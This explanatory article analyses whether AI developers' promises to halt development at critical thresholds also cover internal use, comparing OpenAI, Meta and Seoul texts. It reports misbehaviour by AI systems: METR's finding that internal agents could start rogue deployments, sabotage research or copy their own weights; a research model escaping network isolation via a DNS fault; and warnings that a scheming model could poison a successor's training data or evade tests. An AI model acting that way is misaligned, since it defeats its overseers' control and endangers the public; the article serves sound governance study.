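# Promises to halt AI development at a critical threshold, and whether they restrict internal use

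## Safety frameworks, development and internal use

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model has them. Some frameworks contain a halt clause, a promise to stop training or developing a model at a stated level of danger, usually until safeguards exist. Developers also use their models inside the company, often before any customer has access. This internal use, also called internal deployment, covers anything that staff or automated agents do with a model other than train or test it. Halt clauses usually use the word "development", and it is often unclear whether that includes internal use.

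### Thresholds and the duties they trigger

A framework's duties begin when the company formally decides that a model has reached a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability. This decision is called a capability determination. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy. It graded each as low, medium, high or critical. One test for a high grade in cybersecurity was whether a model could find and demonstrate valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help. A model was graded critical if it could produce working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects, or if it could devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

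OpenAI planned to score each model twice, once without its protections and once with them. For the first score, it would use versions tuned for the misuse in question, so that testers saw the worst case they knew of. It would test before, during and after training, and again whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. The tests would include checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at some point in training that the company can run without training them further.

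The duties mostly concern safeguards and security controls. Safeguards reduce the harm a model can do, whether a malicious user directs it or it acts on its own. Security controls protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and the systems it runs on from theft and intrusion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, compared three policies in an early edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found safeguards and security controls in each, along with conditions for halting development and deployment when a developer's mitigations fall short.

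### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data. It then usually trains the model further with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how the attempts score. Testers examine the model during this process. Staff then start using it in their own work, and the company may later offer it to outside people or organisations, which is called external deployment.

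OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 2026, similarly distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections for each. During research, OpenAI relies on sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and monitors it closely. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site ITHome, reports from the same statement that once a model enters internal deployment, employees can give it access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and the company's internal infrastructure, which increases the risk. The risk can therefore rise even if the model has not become more capable.

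In practice, development and internal use overlap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". It also cites OpenAI's account of how its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. A company can therefore use a version of a model while still training it, sometimes to help with that training.

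A hypothetical company has trained a model but not released it. Several hundred of its engineers use the model every day to write code and run experiments, and many leave agents built on it working unattended for hours. Tests then show that the model has crossed a threshold at which the company's framework forbids release. The engineers' work doesn't change, because the rule applies to release and they use the model internally.

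If the framework also forbids further development, the effect depends on what "development" means. If it means changing the model through more training, this ban stops nothing either, because training is over. If it also includes the work a company does with a model on the way to a product, the engineers may have to stop, and the case for stopping looks strongest for those whose experiments help build the model's successor. Ordinary usage supports both readings. In the broader sense, a drug stays "in development" through years of trials after chemists have settled on the molecule.

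Other conditions on training have the same problem. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a particular activity is acceptably safe. The company in the example has no run to continue, so it would not have to produce this documentation for its engineers' daily work.

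### How an unreleased model can cause harm

Car makers crash-test cars before selling them because the main danger is to the people who buy and drive them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this approach is a poor fit for powerful AI models, since merely possessing one or using it internally can endanger the public. The article compares these models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where precautions begin in the laboratory. The article and METR's later work point to three ways an unreleased model can cause harm.

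According to METR, an agent with access to company systems could act without authorisation by sabotaging research, copying its own weights to outside hardware, or recruiting human helpers through persuasion or coercion. For its later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months.

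This is a judgement about what could happen, and METR openly describes the conditions under which it was made. Companies could leave the exercise silently and redact their non-public information, and METR withheld some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. The worry has since become less hypothetical. According to ITHome's report, on 20 September 2026 a research model in training at OpenAI exploited a configuration fault in DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to get around network isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The episode is evidence that models can break out of their limits, but not about internal use as such, because the model was still in training, where a halt clause plainly applies. OpenAI had already acknowledged in August,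 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

People may also misuse the model. Employees might use it for their own ends, for ideological or practical reasons, and METR doubts that society wants a few individuals to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. Outsiders might steal the weights and run the model without the company's restrictions. METR based both points on incentives and cited no recorded cases. Charnock and colleagues, citing earlier research, add that internal systems could concentrate power within the companies that own them.

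A model may also do exactly what its users ask and speed up AI research beyond what anyone can properly oversee. OpenAI described an extreme case in 2023, warning that a model able to conduct AI research fully autonomously "could set off an intelligence explosion", a runaway series of improvements. Charnock and colleagues report Anthropic's figure of a fourfold average productivity gain among staff who used Mythos Preview. A company's own estimate of staff productivity is weak evidence about the overall pace of research, which also depends on computing power and how long experiments take. Still, the concern has spread well beyond specialists. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes calls for new regulation after a report on how much Anthropic had accelerated its model development with AI.

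Faster research also makes unauthorised action harder to catch. Charnock and colleagues note that a misaligned model helping to build its successor could manipulate safety research, plant vulnerabilities in code or poison the successor's training data. They therefore want developers to disclose the proportion of changes to their training systems that a human expert reviews. If that proportion falls while the number of changes rises, more changes are made without expert review.

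The effect of halting training depends on the danger. METR points out that a company can end the risks of internal use by ending the use, just as it can end the risks of public access by withdrawing the model. Training is harder to undo, because once the weights exist, someone can steal them even if the company never trains the model again. If the company in the example stopped all further training of its model and changed nothing else, its agents would keep running, its staff would keep their access, and the existing weights could still be stolen.

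### Where the promise to stop came from

OpenAI published its framework on 18 December 2023 and credited other companies with having published similar policies, called "Responsible Scaling Policies", before it. Under the framework, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored medium or below once mitigations were in place, and only models that scored high or below "can be developed further". If a model reached critical before mitigations, or if OpenAI forecast that it would, the company committed to having enough mitigations in place by that point to lower the score to high.

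OpenAI qualified the second limit in the same passage. It did not intend to rule out "safety-enhancing development", and it could keep making a model more capable if it could reasonably assure itself that this was safe. The promise to stop was therefore conditional from the beginning. The passage contains no rule on whether employees may keep using a model that has reached the critical threshold.

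The closest the document comes to such a rule is in its "Asset Protection" section, where OpenAI undertook to tighten security once a model reached at least high risk before mitigations. This "might require" the company to limit access immediately to a short list of named people, with strict approval, and to run the model only in restricted environments. For the several hundred engineers in the example, these measures could matter more than the halt clause, and they would take effect at a lower threshold. But OpenAI offered them as possibilities for its security team to assess. Their stated purpose was to stop anyone from exploiting or stealing the model, so an approved engineer could still have used it for ordinary work.

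The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical threshold, "irrespective of deployment plans". By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The promise became international at the AI summit in Seoul, where the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to voluntary commitments. The governments' text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each company to publish a safety framework and set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Under the halt clause in paragraph IV, companies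 are to develop and deploy a model further only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigations can keep the risk below them.

The commitments do not specify whether a company's own engineers may use a model that has crossed a threshold. They do not mention internal use, and they define "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy". The signatories do undertake to guard unreleased weights against theft and insider threats, and to assess risks across a model's whole life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

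Much therefore depends on the verb "deploy", which the Seoul text does not define. Charnock and colleagues quote a definition of internal deployment, common in recent research, as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. If "deploy" includes internal deployment, the promise covers the engineers in the example. If it means only release to the public, the promise covers them only to the extent that their work counts as development. The words "at all" favour the wider sense, since a company that keeps hundreds of people working with a model has not really given it up. But the text names training and deployment as the moments for assessing risk and mentions no stage of internal use between them, which favours the narrower sense.

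In the UK government's press release on the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promise "to halt their models" in cases of extreme risk until they can make them safe. Halting a model suggests switching it off for everyone, including employees, but that was Bengio's description, and the signatories agreed only to the narrower wording about developing and deploying. In the same release, OpenAI's representative presented its Preparedness Framework as an example of the practices the commitments would promote. OpenAI (2025) cited the framework again when it reported on its progress before the Paris summit of February 2025, describing it as a guide to the "safe deployment" of its most advanced models.

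Later rules explicitly mention internal use. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on frontier AI, requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments, as Charnock and colleagues explain.

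## What OpenAI, Meta and other developers promise to stop

Unlike California's law, the promises to stop development come from the companies themselves, which can rewrite them and have done so. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contained the company's first halt clause, and version 2, published on 15 April 2025, contains another. Meta's promise to stop development appeared in version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, dated 3 February 2025 (Meta, 2025). On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced that document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which labels the highest risk level "Develop with Mitigations" instead of "Stop development".

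The table lists these four texts and the Seoul commitments by date. OpenAI and Meta both use the words "high" and "critical", but OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, while Meta's describe how much a model would contribute to a catastrophe, which Meta judges partly by how it plans to deploy the model.

| Text | Trigger | What stops | What ends the stop | Who decides | Internal use or access |
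|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Beta version, 18 December 2023 | A model scores critical before mitigations, or OpenAI forecasts that it will | Further development, except safety work | Mitigations that bring the score down to high or below | The CEO or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | No rule on use; possible limits on access from high upwards |
| Seoul commitments, 21 May 2024 | No mitigation can keep the risk below the company's own thresholds | Developing or deploying the model "at all" | By implication, mitigations that keep the risk below the thresholds | Each company | Not mentioned |
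| Meta, version 1.1, 3 February 2025 | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Development | Adequate mitigations, or a reassessment that moves the model to a lower level | Senior decision-makers, not named | Access only for "a small number of experts" at critical and "a core research team" at high |
| OpenAI, version 2, 15 April 2025 | A model reaches Critical in any of three categories | "Further development" | OpenAI specifies safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group and under a board committee's oversight | At Critical, only in a section title; at High, a rule on large-scale internal deployment for cybersecurity |
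| Meta, version 2, 7 April 2026 | Continued development could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, or deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Development, unless the risk is within "acceptable levels" | Safeguards that Meta has put in place and validated | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Tighter access to weights; internal deployment counts as deployment; reports on internal-use risk |

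### OpenAI's rule of 2023

The 2023 rule lets development continue once mitigations have lowered a model's score to high, so it limits the danger that remains after OpenAI has added its protections, not the model's ability. OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that such a model would not begin critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

OpenAI illustrated the rule with an invented case. Its testing team discovers a much better way of prompting models, and under new projections, a model still in training will reach critical in cybersecurity within six months. The Safety Advisory Group, a cross-company panel, accepts the evidence, and the CEO agrees. OpenAI then stops training and developing the model until it has mitigations that will keep the score at high or below, and it strengthens security against theft. The team keeps testing every month. If OpenAI can find a qualified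 outside auditor, the auditor confirms that the mitigations are good enough before anyone starts the work that would take the model to critical.

In this case a forecast is enough to trigger the halt, so the company stops before the model has the dangerous ability. OpenAI did not explain what employees could do with existing checkpoints during the halt. A footnote describes development as activities "to enhance the technology" and deployment as ways of releasing it "for external impact". An engineer who uses a checkpoint to write code is not obviously doing either.

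OpenAI called pausing development or deployment a last resort that might be necessary, and asked the advisory group to recommend measures that disrupted as little as possible. The group could not block a decision, because the CEO, or someone the CEO designated, could decide without it.

### "Halt further development"

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI kept the High and Critical levels and dropped low and medium, which had played no part in its decisions. It also removed persuasion from the list of dangers and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. Three categories remained: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. In each, OpenAI is concerned with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars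 in damage. A High model makes existing routes to such harm significantly more dangerous, while a Critical model could open a new route with no ready precedent.

The revision changed the threshold as well as the duty. In cybersecurity, a Critical model used to be one that could produce exploits for all software projects. Now it only has to produce them for "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a model could reach sooner. In self-improvement, a model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

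The framework's main table contains almost the same instruction for all three Critical thresholds. OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls "that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this could allow OpenAI to resume development once it has specified adequate protections, before anyone has built or tested them.

Under other, more demanding passages, a system that reaches Critical needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm while the system is still in development. Together, the passages seem to mean that OpenAI first stops until a standard exists, then develops the model only with safeguards good enough for the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, supports this reading, noting that OpenAI had "not yet specified" its responses to Critical thresholds.

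The new rule is looser than the 2023 rule in one way and stricter in another. Under the 2023 rule, development could resume once the model's score after mitigations was high or below, and OpenAI had to test the model with those mitigations in place to get that score. The new rule requires OpenAI only to specify a standard, which it can do without a test. But the 2023 rule exempted work that made a model safer, and the new one does not. Taken literally, the new rule would require OpenAI to stop even the training meant to make a Critical model behave better.

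The halt also depends on a formal decision. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the model's abilities and may conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper testing. Test results inform this decision, but OpenAI also allows judgement based on all the evidence. The group then sends its recommendations to the company's leadership, which may reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the revision, likewise describes the group as advising on deployment and the leadership as deciding.

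Another provision could make the standard easier to meet. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI does not say whether this could shorten a halt. But the halt lasts only until the company has specified a Critical standard, and a less demanding standard would presumably be quicker to write.

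### "Internal use" in a section title

Section 4.4 of version 2, which deals with Critical models, is titled "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development". The title lists internal use and further development separately and implies that extra safeguards should come before both.

In the short text below the title, OpenAI writes that models that have reached Critical, or that it forecasts will reach it, deserve "extreme caution" and need additional safeguards and security controls during development. The approach must hold up against malicious people inside and outside the company and against a misaligned model. Although the title mentions internal use, the text does not tell employees whether to stop using a Critical model.

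OpenAI was more explicit about the lower threshold, High. Once a model reaches High in cybersecurity, "large-scale internal deployment" requires safeguards against misalignment. The earlier example of several hundred engineers with agents running unattended for hours could well count as large-scale. A model that reaches Critical would normally have passed High already, so the requirement presumably still applies. However, it allows internal deployment if the safeguards are in place. The main table has no matching rule for biology or self-improvement. At High, both require security controls, and biology also requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment.

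Even the cybersecurity rule left one careful reader in some doubt. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the measures that the High threshold triggers, but qualifies this with "probably".

OpenAI probably didn't leave the gap at Critical because it overlooked internal use. It wrote a rule about internal use for one category, and its framework covered "significant agents deployed only internally" if they were substantially more capable than earlier systems. OpenAI may have meant the halt to cover internal use, or it may equally have left the matter for the next revision, which it expected to publish before the question arose in practice.

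### The update that OpenAI expected to make first

In section 4.4, OpenAI stated that it had no models with Critical abilities and that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level. This was weaker than a promise, but it mattered because under the April 2025 text the company must stop development until it has a standard, and the update was the natural place to set one.

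In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), having concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the framework to cover safeguards in both training and deployment, but it had not yet published the revision.

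OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that the model met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The post's mention of the framework links to the announcement of the April 2025 version. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for safety cases in training.

On this evidence, a model reached Critical before the update appeared. The instruction to halt therefore first applied while the framework still lacked a standard for ending the halt. OpenAI did not necessarily break its promise, because it had stated an expectation and the table does not require it to set the standard in the framework itself. It could have specified safeguards in another document, possibly an unpublished one, though outsiders would then find it hard to tell when the halt had ended.

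Without the revision, the wording on internal use also stayed the same. By November, OpenAI was describing internal deployment as a separate stage that a model could enter only after a safety review. That description is much closer to a rule for employees than anything in section 4.4, but it came after the first Critical designation.

### Meta's promise to stop and its limits on access

Meta published its first framework in response to the Seoul commitments. Meta began with the catastrophes it wanted to prevent and worked backwards to the chains of events that could cause them, which it called threat scenarios. One was a fully automated attack on the network of a large company that had installed every security update and followed best practice.

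A model reached the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Both conditions narrowed the promise. A model that made an attack easier alongside other tools would not uniquely enable it. Because the second condition depended on the planned deployment, the same model could count as critical if Meta meant to publish its weights but less than critical if it meant to keep them private.

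If a model met both conditions, Meta promised, "we will stop development". It would first pause development while staff looked for mitigations and checked whether any other barriers to the catastrophe remained. If they found one, Meta would add new scenarios to its framework and reassess the same model, which could then receive a lower rating. If they found none, Meta would not develop the model further until it had identified adequate mitigations.

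Meta also limited who could access the model, whether or not training continued. At the critical level, access was "strictly limited to a small number of experts". At the high level, where the main instruction was "Do not release", access was limited to "a core research team". In the earlier example, most of the several hundred engineers would lose access at the high level, before any promise to stop development applied.

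Meta listed the limits as security measures, alongside protections against hacking and theft. At the critical level, it promised those protections only as far as they were technically feasible and "commercially practicable". That condition seems to apply only to the protections, but it could also be read as applying to the limit on who has access.

Meta's strict limit covered how many experts could use a critical model, but not what they used it for or how many automated agents they ran. Five researchers with permission could in principle run thousands of copies on ordinary research. The limit would make it less likely that a careless or malicious employee misused the model, but it would do much less about agents that acted without authorisation.

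Version 1.1 also mentions internal use in its description of risk assessments, where Meta listed internal deployment, limited release and full release as the kinds of "planned release" it would consider. If "release" has the same meaning in "Do not release", a high rating would forbid internal deployment too. That fits with limiting the model to a core research team, although Meta never drew the connection.

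### From "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

The change log of Meta's 2026 framework records that the critical level went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta adds that every level now permits the company to proceed once it has validated sufficient mitigations. In the 2025 introduction, Meta wrote that if it could not mitigate a critical model, it would stop development and implement the measures in its table. The 2026 introduction keeps the sentence about the table but omits the words about stopping.

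Meta's detailed text still includes a conditional halt. If a model is critical, Meta will continue development only once it has completed its risk assessments and has "defined, implemented and validated" safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. In practice, Meta must stop if it has no such safeguards. Version 1.1 set a weaker condition for resuming, since Meta only had to identify adequate mitigations. The table is looser than the text. It allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", without saying what is acceptable, so someone inside Meta could cite it to justify continuing when the text requires a halt.

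Meta also widened the trigger. A model now reaches critical if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning it would be a material factor. Meta says this might happen, for example, during training or while building software around the model. The older test, whether the model uniquely enables a scenario, still applies to deployment and now also covers new catastrophic risks that Meta cannot adequately describe or limit. Meta also added loss of control to its list of dangers and noted that it could occur with any kind of deployment, including internal deployment.

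Meta's limits on access became weaker. It no longer promises to restrict access to a small number of experts or the core research team. At either level, it will now start "protocols for heightened access controls to model weights", and at the critical level the qualification about commercial practicability remains. Few employees need the weights to use a model. An engineer can send it work through an internal tool, and run agents on it for days, without being able to copy the weights. Meta could therefore tighten access to the weights considerably without changing how that engineer uses the model.

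One passage suggests that Meta still connects access with development. Meta describes the measures needed to protect some critical models, including sharply narrowing access to the weights, as "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because more of the team has to work with the model. Development would then stop because of the limit on access, but a company can also end training without changing who has access.

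Meta's definitions may restrict internal use more than its critical level does. Meta defines development as training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model before deployment or release. It defines deployment to include internal deployment, where only Meta's personnel can use the model. Since a model at the critical or high level may be deployed only with validated mitigations, that condition could apply to use by Meta's own engineers. But Meta also says that not every requirement applies to every type of deployment, and its rules for chemical and biological risks refer to external deployment. Even with these limits, the case that the rules cover employees is stronger than under OpenAI's section 4.4.

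When Meta rates a model for chemical and biological risks, it considers internal use. It can rate the model critical partly because the model could contribute to a threat scenario before full deployment, including through "internal usage". Meta also promises to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use regularly and to give the authorities a summary "as appropriate".

Meta's new framework names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the people who assign a model's risk level before mitigations. Either can approve deployment, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Version 1.1 referred only to a leadership team and senior decision-makers. Meta is less clear about who decides whether development of a critical model may resume.

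Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous". The wider trigger, the added risks and the requirement to validate safeguards partly support that description. The announcement did not mention that Meta had dropped the instruction to stop or removed the limits on how many people could use its most dangerous models.

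### The other companies that signed at Seoul

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and xAI also made the Seoul promise to stop if no mitigation would be enough, but each company judges for itself whether that is the case. Each company's framework has to specify the other details, including who decides and who keeps access to the model. Without them, an outsider could hardly tell whether the company had kept its promise.

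A company can withdraw a promise in its own framework, as Anthropic has done with its pledge to pause, but that does not cancel what the company agreed to at Seoul. Although the highest level in Meta's own framework now begins with the word "Develop", Meta still promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if no mitigation could keep its risk below Meta's thresholds.

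## Four views of whether a promise to stop development governs internal use

OpenAI and Meta have not stated plainly whether a promise to stop developing a model also restricts employees' use of it. There are four main views on how to deal with this. The first is that the promise already covers internal use. Researchers who study internal deployment want separate rules that apply much earlier. Critics of the frameworks consider the promises too vague, or too easy to change, to count as commitments. Anthropic and some of its staff argue that a company should not promise to stop unilaterally. These views overlap, and someone who thinks the promise covers internal use may still doubt that the company will keep it.

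### The promise already covers internal use

A promise not to develop a model without adequate safeguards applies well before release, when only the company's own staff are using the model. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that its duties for Critical models apply "irrespective of deployment plans", so it cannot avoid them by keeping a model in-house. On this reading, employees may use a Critical model only once OpenAI has adequate safeguards, whether or not training continues.

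No one outside OpenAI seems to have published a defence of this reading, and OpenAI has not explicitly adopted it. The case for it rests on the dangers OpenAI wanted to prevent and on its later statements about Astra.

The best argument that the promise covers internal use comes from the threshold for AI self-improvement. A model can reach Critical by greatly speeding up OpenAI's own research, which it can do only if the company's researchers use it. If the halt covered only training, OpenAI could stop training the model and keep using it to design the next one, which is the danger the threshold describes.

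The cybersecurity threshold also supports reading the promise as a limit on internal use. OpenAI listed its own infrastructure, along with military and industrial systems, among the possible targets of a Critical model. Its rule on large-scale internal deployment already applies at High, so it would be strange to restrict employees less at Critical, when the model is more dangerous.

OpenAI's response to Astra also fits this reading. In August 2026, after concluding that the model might be Critical, OpenAI paused "internal activities involving Astra" that did not meet its stricter security requirements. "Internal activities" is a broader term than "training". Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. In September, OpenAI wrote that the danger of a model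 acting without authorisation applies to "internal development" as well as external deployment.

### Internal use needs its own rules

Other researchers treat using a model as a different activity from developing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define development as the stage when a company is building tools that are not yet operational, whereas an internally deployed system is already performing tasks and creating value. By these definitions, a promise to stop development would not affect the several hundred engineers in the earlier example. Kwon and Casper studied US and EU laws, not companies' own frameworks, but the distinction can apply to both.

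Their case for paying attention to internal use rests largely on how companies set up models for their own staff, with powers that a chatbot customer doesn't have. A company may give employees a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. It may also let the model read private code, write experimental code and start training runs. Employees with the right permissions can change the model's instructions, and one AI system can call on others with little human oversight.

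The danger depends on access as well as ability, so a company could take serious risks with a model well below Critical, the highest threshold. A promise to stop at that threshold does not protect against those risks. For example, a model that cannot break into a hardened operating system might still damage a training run if someone has given it permission to change the code.

Internal systems also change more often than public ones. Kwon and Casper point out that a company with no customers has less reason to keep a version of its model stable. It can keep training the model on private data and connecting it to other systems, without a release date to prompt a new safety review. Outsiders are unlikely to notice a problem, because there are no public users to report one. Yet the public has a stake in these decisions even if every released product is safe, because companies use their internal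 models to build later ones.

Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, write that companies use their most powerful systems for months before releasing them. They think current security measures are probably too weak to stop advanced attackers, including governments, and recommend that AI companies learn from the strict security practices of nuclear and biological research. They also want the US government to evaluate more internal systems and provide intelligence support to help companies defend themselves.

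In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. They propose that whenever a developer internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, it write a risk report arguing that the model is safe to deploy. This duty would apply even if the model had not reached a critical threshold. The company in the example would have had to argue that its model was safe before its engineers began relying on it, and long before a test showed that the model had reached the threshold.

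In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues want companies to apply the tripwires in their safety frameworks (thresholds that trigger new duties) to internal deployment as well. They also recommend policies on who may use internal systems and for what, and bodies to oversee that use. Charnock and colleagues focus on getting developers to disclose information about an internal model's capabilities and uses, the people responsible for it, and the company's safety measures.

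Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), already has a threshold that depends partly on use. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough to plausibly carry out sabotage making a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models that AI companies use extensively themselves. It promises to report on such systems' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk, and recommends that developers make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage.

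These proposals are compatible with a halt clause. A company could restrict and monitor daily use from the beginning and still promise to stop if a model became too dangerous for those measures. The company would then need the halt only as a last resort, not to govern ordinary work.

### The promise is too weak to count as a commitment

Critics of the frameworks have a more basic objection. Even if "development" included internal use, they doubt that the promise would bind the company.

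Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, made this case about OpenAI's 2025 framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He credited OpenAI with considering the risk of a misaligned model causing harm during internal deployment, which the 2023 version had covered in one sentence. But he concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not say how confident it must be that its safeguards work. At the High threshold, for example, safeguards against misalignment must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Stein-Perlman objected that this wording could describe the right standard for any level of danger, so it doesn't specify what is enough.

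Stein-Perlman also criticised the evidence that OpenAI might accept, which could include tests of how a model behaves, or even the behaviour of earlier models. He argued that such tests cannot provide strong evidence that a model is not scheming (secretly working against its developers), because a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurred during testing.

Stein-Perlman found another gap at the High threshold for AI self-improvement. A model at that level helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a highly capable research engineer would, but the threshold triggers only security controls. He tentatively wanted internal deployment of such a model to require safeguards against misalignment as well. A rule about internal use would then apply before a model reached the Critical threshold.

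He also distrusted the people who apply the framework. He advised readers to assume that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants, and he did not expect the company's advisory group or board to object successfully. As evidence, he said OpenAI had ignored its 2023 promise that independent auditors would check its test results. He considered other companies' frameworks "quite inadequate too".

Under its 2025 promise, Meta could avoid a halt by planning a narrower deployment or by pointing to mitigations so restrictive that they would make the model safe but much less useful. The Center for AI Policy, which called for binding safety rules, criticised the requirement that a model "uniquely enable" a catastrophe in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025). It asked whether a model would still count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. It also objected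 that a model had to have all the abilities a threat required, so one that helped with a single important step might not reach the threshold.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, examining what OpenAI's policy demands, requests, encourages or allows. It calls the framework "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and finds that OpenAI requests tests for a small minority of AI risks but does not strictly demand any, and that the CEO can choose to deploy dangerous models without anyone else's agreement.

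Companies can also change their promises as models improve. The rewrite OpenAI was preparing in August 2026 may strengthen its policy, since the company was also adding monitoring across its development process, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But Anthropic's February 2026 revision removed a promise not to proceed when that would be dangerous. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated the change as a matter of trust and asked how far Anthropic had broken its word.

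These critics think a better definition of "development" would not be enough, because the company would still interpret it, judge whether its safeguards were sufficient and decide whether to keep the policy.

### Stopping is the wrong remedy

Anthropic's main argument for dropping its pledge is that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made the same case to *Time*, saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining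 safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Holden Karnofsky (2026) gives the fullest defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He led the revision at Anthropic but was giving his own views. He argued that the old promise put pressure on the people who assessed risk. If they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop or slow its work for a long time, so they had a strong reason to find that it had not. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself.

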